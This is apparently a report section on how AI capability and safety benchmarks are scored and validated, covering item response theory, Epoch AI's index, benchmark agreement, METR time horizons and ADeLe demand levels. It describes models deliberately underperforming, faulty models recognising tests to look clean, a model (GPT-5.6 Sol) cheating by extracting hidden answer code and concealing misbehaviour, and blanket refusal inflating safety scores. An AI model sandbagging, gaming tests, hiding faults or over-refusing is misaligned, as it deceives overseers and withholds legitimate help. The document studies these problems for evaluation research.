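The problem also affects attempts to catch models that deliberately underperform. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They looked for models that failed easy questions while passing much harder ones. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, this method caught 90% of runs in which a model was told to underperform on certain categories of question.

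"Easy" here means easy for those 192 models, so an honest model with unusual training might also look suspicious. The method worked less well on models that underperformed throughout, because they looked like ordinary models with a different ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of those runs by comparing a model's ability on 40 questions with its own earlier record. That comparison depends much less on how other models behave.

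### Why do index scores change?

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from all the benchmark scores at once. It warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if the model's own data haven't changed. The table compares Epoch AI's mid-2026 values with values from other editions. The other value for Gemini 3 Pro comes from an earlier Epoch AI table, and the one for o3 comes from a later one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) quotes the other values for the two Claude models.

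| Model | Mid-2026 edition | Other edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 153.99 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.62 | 149.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.83 | 142.0 | 0.2 |
| o3 | 147.10 | 147.06 | 0.04 |

These shifts are small. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 0.56 points is about two weeks of progress. But a shift of that size could still reverse a close ranking. In the mid-2026 edition, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, a gap about half as large as the shift for Gemini 3 Pro.

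Epoch AI fixes the scale's origin and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither can explain the shifts. Adding models could cause them by changing the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. New results for the model itself could also cause them, but those results are ordinary evidence and involve no circularity.

New results for one of the two fixed models could also change every other model's index value. Suppose that before rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.80 and GPT-5 has 2.60, so that one unit of capability equals 25 index points. A third model at 2.70 gets an index value of 152.5. If new tests then raise GPT-5 to 2.65, one unit equals 23.5 points and the third model, still at 2.70, drops to 151.2.

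Some changes in the index come from how it is calculated. An older table by Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini 141.96 at its medium reasoning setting, while the mid-2026 table gives it 145.83 at both medium and high. The score rose by nearly 4 points probably because Epoch AI began scoring each model once instead of scoring each setting separately. The interval for o3 narrowed from 8.6 points in mid-2026 to 3.2 in the later table, although the score hardly moved, so Epoch AI has probably changed how it calculates intervals too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model.

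The published tables don't separate these causes, but researchers could, since Epoch AI makes the index's code public. They would start with an old edition's data and add only the results of new models, keeping the existing models' results, the list of benchmarks and the method unchanged. Any change in the existing models' scores would then come from adding the new models. Adding the existing models' new results afterwards would show how much those contribute.

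Another option is to calculate the difficulties once and use them to score later entrants. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend this for competitions with several rounds, with an update when the population has changed significantly. Reusing the difficulties keeps old scores fixed but also preserves any bias from the original group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need a new calibration.

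Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also suggest calibrating the scale with systems whose relative ability researchers already know. They cite a study that used random forests, programs that combine the votes of many decision trees, and gauged each forest's ability by its number of trees. Researchers could do something similar with one language model by giving it different amounts of time to reason. They can also avoid using other models by working out a task's difficulty from its demands.

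### Benchmarks that separate current models

Epoch AI prefers benchmarks on which models haven't yet reached the maximum score, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a question that every model passes or every model fails "useless". Such a question can't help rank those models, and an item response model can't assign it a difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to leave out 8 of their 49 Atari games, seven because no program matched human performance and one because every program did.

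In safety testing, the items that researchers drop may be important. Suppose all 192 models refuse a certain dangerous request. The request doesn't help rank them, so a researcher removes it from the test. If a 193rd model would have helped, the shortened test won't detect that.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the full set. Each test estimates one broad ability to within about 0.05 standard deviations of the estimate from all the questions. The tests can therefore place a model with few questions if it behaves like the ones in the study, but they can't replace questions where a single wrong answer matters.

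If there are few models, selecting questions that correlate with their overall scores can also favor questions that do so by chance. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions that have nothing to do with ability and ten models whose overall scores are already known. About 25 of the questions will correlate with those scores at 0.63 or more by chance. If the researcher keeps those 25, they will appear to separate strong models from weak ones until someone tests them on new models.

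The choice of benchmarks also affects how developers train. A good score on a benchmark that separates current models is worth advertising, so developers have a reason to train for it. Epoch AI acknowledges that this training can make its index overestimate some models. If every developer does it to the same extent, the ranking may hardly change, but the trend will overstate progress on other tasks. Once scores on the benchmark approach 100%, researchers replace it with one that current models do badly on, and developers start to train for that one.

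Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo looked for signs that more able programs had become narrower. They call a program general if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails above it, rather than succeeding at a scattered selection of games. Ability was almost uncorrelated with generality, at −0.16 for the Atari programs and −0.03 for entrants in a game-playing competition. The two researchers take this as reassurance that progress had not reduced generality.

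But this check uses difficulties estimated from the same programs. If all the developers had tuned their programs to the same games, those games would count as easy and the programs would look general. The competition provides a better safeguard, because its organisers test the programs on games the developers haven't seen.

### Tests that share a fault

Researchers often argue that a new benchmark is valid by showing that it correlates with established ones. Suppose that 40% of the variance in an established test comes from the ability it is meant to measure, 40% from some fault and 20% from random error. A new test with the same fault and the same proportions will correlate with it at 0.80, although each test correlates with the ability at only 0.63. A much better test, with 80% of its variance from the ability and none from the fault, will correlate with the established test at only 0.57,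 so it will look less valid.

Safety benchmarks are a likely example. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward a model for refusing harmful requests, rank models very similarly. A model that refused every request would do well on both. Models that scored higher on these benchmarks tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only sound harmful. So HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may agree partly because both measure a general reluctance to answer. Averaging them into one safety score would then count that reluctance twice.

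Ho and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without adding any new questions.

Two capability indices can agree partly because they include the same benchmarks. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived capability scores from 923,158 records across 30 benchmarks for AI agents. The resulting ranking correlated with Epoch AI's at 0.84. But at least six of the 30 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, also appear in the list that Ho and colleagues used, so some of the agreement comes from counting the same tests in both indices.

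Agreement between measures about a trend needs similar care. Epoch AI reports that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both measures cover many of the same models and rely heavily on tasks a computer can mark. Developers were also turning to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and is easiest to apply to such tasks. The acceleration may be real for these tasks but smaller on others.

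In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed finding such shared faults by measuring several traits, each with several methods. If two tests of the same trait agree only when they use the same method, the method explains the agreement. For example, researchers could measure honesty and mathematical skill, each with multiple-choice questions and with long conversations. If the multiple-choice honesty scores correlate more strongly with the multiple-choice mathematics scores than with the honesty scores from conversations, the multiple-choice test isn't a good measure of honesty.

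### Test accuracy without a reference standard

Without a reference standard, researchers can't count a test's errors directly. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests from how often they agree. Their method is a form of latent class analysis, which assumes that every case belongs to one of a few unobserved groups. Here the groups are faulty and clean models.

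If we run two tests on the same group of models, each model is flagged by both tests, only test A, only test B, or neither. The numbers of models in these four groups must add up to the total, so only three are independent. Three counts are too few to determine five unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity), so many combinations of values would fit the data.

Another group with a different prevalence adds three more counts and only one more unknown, which makes six of each. This invented example has 2,000 models in each group:

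| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the model | 725 | 153 |
| Only test A flags it | 275 | 207 |
| Only test B flags it | 125 | 97 |
| Neither test flags it | 875 | 1,543 |

Write p₁ and p₂ for the prevalence in each group, and J for a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Test A flags 50% of group 1 and 18% of group 2, and test B flags 42.5% and 12.5%. If each test is equally accurate in both groups, the gaps between these rates depend only on J and the difference in prevalence:

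0.32 = (p₁ − p₂) × J(A)

0.30 = (p₁ − p₂) × J(B)

The tests also agree more often than chance would explain. Both flag 36.25% of group 1, whereas unrelated tests would both flag 0.50 × 0.425, or 21.25%. The excess is 0.15, and the same calculation gives 0.054 for group 2. If the tests make their errors independently:

0.15 = p₁ × (1 − p₁) × J(A) × J(B)

0.054 = p₂ × (1 − p₂) × J(A) × J(B)

The solution is a prevalence of 50% in group 1 and 10% in group 2. Test A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and test B has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The equations have one other solution, in which both tests are worse than chance, and researchers have to rule it out by assumption.

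This is an impressive result from data in which nobody knows the status of a single model. It depends on five assumptions:

- The two groups differ in prevalence.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.
- Among faulty models, and among clean ones, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other.
- The tests are better than chance.
- The models are separate cases.

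Researchers can probably find groups of AI models in which the prevalence of faults differs, such as models trained in different ways. But the kinds of faults are likely to differ too, which undermines the assumption of equal accuracy across groups. In AuditBench, for example, the auditing agent succeeded more than twice as often on models trained one way as on models trained another way.

The assumption of independent errors is even less safe. Suppose a third of the faulty models recognise the tests and behave on both exactly as clean models do. If the true prevalence is 75% in group 1 and 15% in group 2, the expected counts are the same as in the table above. The method will again give sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, but the true figures are 0.63 and 0.55. Its estimates are correct only for the faulty models that don't recognise the tests, because it counts the others as clean.

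Six counts for six unknowns leave no spare data for checking the assumptions. Three tests on two groups would give 14 counts for 8 unknowns, which could expose some kinds of dependence. They wouldn't expose this kind if the hiding models also behaved like clean ones on the third test. Researchers would need some models whose faults they already knew, or a test that doesn't rely on behavior the model can control.

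There are also far too few frontier models for this method to give reliable estimates. Suppose each group has 20 models. In group 1, both tests flag 7 models, only test A flags 3, only test B flags 1, and neither flags 9. In group 2, the same counts are 2, 2, 1 and 15. The method then gives test A a sensitivity of 0.93 and test B 0.76. If just one model in group 1 had been flagged only by test B instead of only by test A, the estimates would be 0.80 and 0.88, and test B would look more sensitive.

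### How scientists calibrated thermometers

Scientists once had to calibrate thermometers without a standard to check them against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how they could tell whether mercury expands evenly as it warms. They would have had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer they already trusted.

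Chang describes how they escaped by improving their standards in stages. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquids expand when warmed. Instruments based on that expansion were more consistent than touch, so scientists could use them to correct it. The instruments also helped them find events that happen at nearly constant temperatures, such as water boiling, to use as fixed points for the scale. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage relied on the one before it and corrected some of its mistakes.

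In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to reject an inaccurate type of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, two instruments of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

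Researchers can test a capability scale in the same way, by dividing the benchmarks into two sets, fitting a scale to each and checking whether both scales give each model the same capability. Regnault varied the glass because he suspected that it mattered. Researchers should likewise divide the benchmarks according to a suspected fault, because a random division would leave both sets with the same faults. For example, one set could contain the benchmarks that developers publicise and the other the ones they don't.

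Agreement between air thermometers didn't prove them right, since they could all have shared an error. Stronger support came from outside thermometry. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the work an ideal heat engine could do, without reference to any particular substance. After small corrections, gas thermometer readings matched his scale.

### Predicting something outside the loop

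A capability scale should predict something that didn't help determine its scores, and predict it better than a simpler measure would. METR's time horizons are a reasonable candidate for this test because they depend on how long tasks take people. The index predicts them with an R² of 0.85.

However, both measures rise with a model's release date. If each correlated with release date at 0.9 and the two had no other connection, they would correlate with each other at 0.81, for an R² of 0.66. Ho and colleagues chose their test models at random, so old and new models appeared on both sides of the split. Predicting the differences between models released in the same few months would be a harder test.

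Forecasts about later models can also be tested against new measurements. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a 5-point increase corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons should double about every 4.3 months.

How much circularity matters also depends on what people use the scale for. Gringras and Salahshoor used the index, along with two other scales including Chatbot Arena's vote-based ratings, to measure how far the models in academic papers lagged behind the best ones available. On the index, the median gap was 10.45 points. Moving a few scores by half a point would hardly affect that conclusion, but it could overturn a developer's claim to first place by 0.29 points.

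Safety scores have had less of this kind of testing. Some of the outcomes that matter most are rare, but developers can measure common ones. They could check whether a model's HarmBench score predicts how often the model helps with real users' harmful requests, and whether it predicts this better than the model's refusal rate on harmless requests does. If the two predict equally well, HarmBench may be measuring little more than reluctance to answer, even if it agrees closely with SORRY-Bench.

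## Can a model be scored without comparing it with other models?

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two ways of interpreting a test score. A norm-referenced score compares a person with others who took the test, as when a school ranks a pupil in the top tenth of her year. A criterion-referenced score compares her with a fixed standard, such as typing 60 words a minute. New pupils joining her year can change her norm-referenced score but not her criterion-referenced one.

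Scales that rate a question's difficulty by how many models solve it still depend on which models were tested. Burden argues for a measure based on the tasks themselves. An AI system that solves 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50%, but neither figure shows how good the systems are, because all the mazes might be easy. He would prefer to report, for example, the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. That result should stay the same if the test gained a hundred small mazes. It is harder to obtain, because the evaluator has to know what makes a maze difficult before looking at the scores.

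### Rating the questions first

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this for language models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each used to rate one kind of demand that a question can make. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+, with three example questions per level. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

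The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o apply every rubric to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They also recorded how easily someone could guess each answer. They only have to do this once, and it doesn't involve answers from the models being tested.

To measure one model's ability on one dimension, they run the model on the questions and calculate its success rate at each level. At level 3 for natural science, say, they use only questions whose other demands are also at level 3 or below, so that a failure is more likely to come from the science. They then fit a curve to the success rates:

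log-odds of success = slope × (ability − demand level)

The result is called a characteristic curve. The formula is that of a simple item response model, but here the difficulty is already known, so the model's own answers are enough to find its ability and slope. The ability is the level at which the model should succeed half the time. (The researchers calculate it from the area under the curve, which usually comes to the same thing.)

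For Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions met the condition for natural science, and its ability came out at 4.3. If its slope were 1.5, the curve would predict these success rates:

| Demand level | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 26% |

The model's average score on those questions was 62%. If the researchers repeated each of the 699 level 5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

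Repeating this for all 18 dimensions gives an ability profile. Across the 15 models in the study, ability in the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better on logic, arithmetic and understanding other minds.

A model can do worse than its profile suggests when a question makes several demands at once. One of the 15, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5 in such dimensions. Each ability score applies to questions where no other demand is higher. If a problem needs three skills and the model has an independent 50% chance of managing each, it will solve one such problem in eight on average.

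### How well do the levels predict success?

Zhou and colleagues tested the levels by using them to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. For each of the 15 models, they trained a program on that model's results. The program received only a question's 18 levels and its guessability score. They compared it with a language model they had fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question's text.

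The measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives the results for each model, including OpenAI's o1, the highest-scoring of the 15:

| Questions to predict | Demand levels, average | Fine-tuned language model, average | Demand levels, o1 only |
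|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Predictions based on the levels hold up better on new benchmarks than predictions based on the question text, as they should if the scale is general. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average even on new benchmarks. But prediction accuracy fell more for o1 than for most models, and developers most need predictions for the most capable models. The researchers attribute the larger drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail.

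This test supports the levels more than the profiles. The program learns from the levels and never uses the 18 ability scores, so its success doesn't show that 4.3 is the right score for Llama's knowledge of science.

Some of the accuracy may also come from differences between whole benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 27% on the chemistry benchmark and 99% on the one about dates, so a program could predict its success fairly well just by recognising the kind of question. In a later study with several of the same researchers, capability levels alone predicted success on 360 questions that were more alike, with an average AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.69. That study also used prompts to change how the models behaved, which may have made them less predictable.

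### Tendencies as well as abilities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. More ability never makes a model do worse, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

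Each question therefore gets a range of suitable tendencies instead of a single level. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the gamble a range of −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. The chance of success is:

chance of success = A × S(a × (tendency − lower limit)) × S(a × (upper limit − tendency))

S turns log-odds into a probability, and the slope a sets how steeply the chance of choosing well falls at the edges of the range. A is a constant that makes that chance 100% in the middle. With a basic slope of 1, adjusted as in the study, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, a model at either limit has a 54% chance, and a model one unit outside the range has a 17% chance.

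The study covered four tendencies: caution about risk, introversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and an artificial preference for red over blue. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the ranges. To check the scales, the researchers used system prompts to tell 12 models to show each tendency at seven strengths, from −3 to +3, and compared the requested strengths with the measured ones. The correlation was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency.

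For introversion, however, it reached 0.90 in only 4 of the 12 models. Either the other models didn't follow the prompts or the scale didn't register the change, and these results can't show which.

Knowing a question's suitable range helped only a little in predicting success. On six benchmarks not designed to test tendencies, adding the ranges to the capability levels raised AUROC by 0.0015 for questions like those in training, which could easily be chance. For unseen benchmarks the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. All six benchmarks measure correctness, so the study doesn't show how well such scales would predict harmful behaviour.

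### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR's time horizons use a simpler measure of difficulty, the time a task takes skilled people. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve showing how its success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Each model has its own curve, so adding a new model doesn't change the others' time horizons.

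A horizon in hours is easier to understand than an ability score of 4.3. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need much more or less time.

The method has become less precise for the newest models. The table shows METR's results for two models from 2026 and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR (2026).

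| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the collection, many curves fit its results equally well, and they cross 50% at very different lengths. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

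GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The way METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, cheats on five, solves three honestly and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR leaves those attempts out and 80% if cheating counts as success.

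METR normally counts cheating as failure. This fairly measures how often the model does the work as asked, but it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

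The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.3 months, the rate implied by Epoch AI's capabilities index, that difference equals about 20 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it judged the model's capability by comparing it with other models. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models.

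Zhou and colleagues have a similar problem with hard questions. Their battery contains few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still solve many of those, so any ability above 5 is an extrapolation. To make the curves eventually fall, they add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight. For a model that rarely fails, the ability estimate depends partly on that assumption. They plan to extend the scales, but the battery on the project's website (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *ADeLe v1.0*) is the original one with 16,108 questions.

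### Who sets the levels?

Both methods remove other AI models from the calculation of a score. They still rely on people to define what counts as difficult.

Zhou and colleagues define a question's level by how many people could answer it. They imagine random samples of 10 people, 100 people, 1,000 people and so on. A question is at level 3 if a sample needs to have 1,000 people before there is a 95% chance that at least one of them would get it right. (The paper actually asks for the highest level that meets the 95% condition, but a larger sample is always more likely to include someone who can answer, so the definition works only with the lowest.) If a share p of people can answer, the chance that at least one person in a sample of n will do so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The levels therefore correspond to these shares:

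| Level | Share of people who could answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Under 0.03% |

Nobody has measured these shares for the 16,108 questions. For knowledge, the researchers matched the levels roughly to stages of education, from primary school to graduate study, and looked at statistics on how many people reach each stage. They then applied the same tenfold steps to reasoning and the other dimensions as a rule of thumb, leaving proper calibration to future work. A level 4 in logic and a level 4 in chemistry may therefore not be equally rare.

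The shares also depend on which people the researchers have in mind. If 1 in 100 adults in one country can answer a question about tax law and 1 in 1,000 can in another, the question is at level 3 in the first country and level 4 in the second. In this respect, the scale resembles a norm-referenced test in which the reference group is people instead of other AI models.

METR's horizons depend on people in a similar way. If METR had timed people who worked half as fast, every task would count as twice as long and every horizon would double, but the order of the models and the rate of progress would stay the same. Timing errors limited to long tasks would be worse, because they would change the horizons of the strongest models but not those of weaker ones.

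In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues call their scales "non-populational", meaning that a model's score doesn't depend on other models and a question's level doesn't depend on other questions. They say that the levels have no ground truth and that human raters aren't a gold standard, and they argue that a rubric is also supported by how well it predicts success.

A scale based on people is stable as long as everyone keeps using the same definition, even if that definition was somewhat arbitrary at first. Horsepower, for example, originally described the work of a horse, but an engine's horsepower doesn't change when somebody builds another engine. A stable scale lets a developer compare this year's model with one from three years ago, which is difficult when the reference group is whatever models happen to exist.

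### How earlier models affect the scales

The method does involve another AI model, GPT-4o, which assigned the levels. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each rubric, with three raters per question, and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3's ratings scored 0.83 and predicted success about as well, while those from a much smaller Llama model scored 0.74 and predicted it somewhat less well. A different rater would therefore produce slightly different ability scores, so researchers should use the same rater when they compare models.

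GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the study, and its results were the easiest to predict. One possible cause is how the researchers cleaned the data. They removed about 12% of the questions because two automatic graders couldn't agree clearly on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly, which left the questions on which its results were clearest. This is a likelier explanation than GPT-4o having rated as hard whatever it found hard itself, because GPT-4o was also the most predictable model for the programs that worked from the text of the questions and never saw its ratings.

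Earlier models also influenced which questions are in the battery. Zhou and colleagues left out any benchmark on which the best models of the time, such as GPT-4, scored above 75% overall. This doesn't change any question's level, but it could make the remaining questions unusually hard for AI. Suppose there are 200 questions at level 2, and models solve 95% of the first hundred and 65% of the second. If the researchers leave out the first hundred, the success rate at level 2 falls from 80% to 65%, and the fitted ability will usually fall too.

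The choice of dimensions raises a similar worry, since researchers may pay most attention to whatever current models do badly. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this by starting from research on human, animal and artificial intelligence. They treat two abilities as separate if many tasks could need a lot of one and little of the other, whether or not the two go together in existing models. This helps keep dimensions such as those for reasoning, which might have revealed little about how models differed before reasoning models arrived. A method that kept only the most informative dimensions could have dropped them.

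Rating how unusual a question is responds to a known weakness of AI tests, which is that a model may have seen similar questions in training. The researchers accept that they may have missed abilities that will matter later, and they expect to add more dimensions. A new dimension wouldn't change existing scores, but until somebody adds it, a model could be exceptionally good or bad at something its profile doesn't cover.

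### From a score to a verdict

Zhou and colleagues also report the "sensitivity" and "specificity" of benchmarks, using their own definitions. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its questions demand that ability at a wide range of levels (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1). It is specific if its average demand on every other ability is below 2. No benchmark in the battery did well on both. One meant to test medical calculation mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. These measures help in choosing a benchmark, but they aren't the shares of cases that a test classifies correctly, so they don't show how often a dangerous model would pass.

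A developer needs a cut-off to base a decision on a model's ability. Suppose it decides to restrict any model whose ability in some area of biology is above 4.0. Its new model scores 3.8, with a standard error of 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 4.0. The developer can be fairly confident that the model is below the cut-off without comparing it with other models.

But the developer still doesn't know whether models below 4.0 are safe. To find out, it would need models independently shown to be dangerous. If 2 of 10 such models scored below 4.0, the cut-off would have a sensitivity of about 0.80. Neither the demand levels nor the time horizons come with a sensitivity figure, and calculating one would require the group of models that these methods were meant to avoid.

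The 50% point isn't an obvious safety limit either. On the curve with an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1.5, the model still succeeds 5% of the time at a demand level of about 6.3. If attempts are independent, someone who can try 20 times and recognise a success has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A 50% success rate is too low for a user who needs the first answer to be right.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That may well be correct, but nobody knows how often conclusions reached this way are wrong.

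Tests for misbehaviour have the same gap. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer such problems, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Checking whether it had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide.
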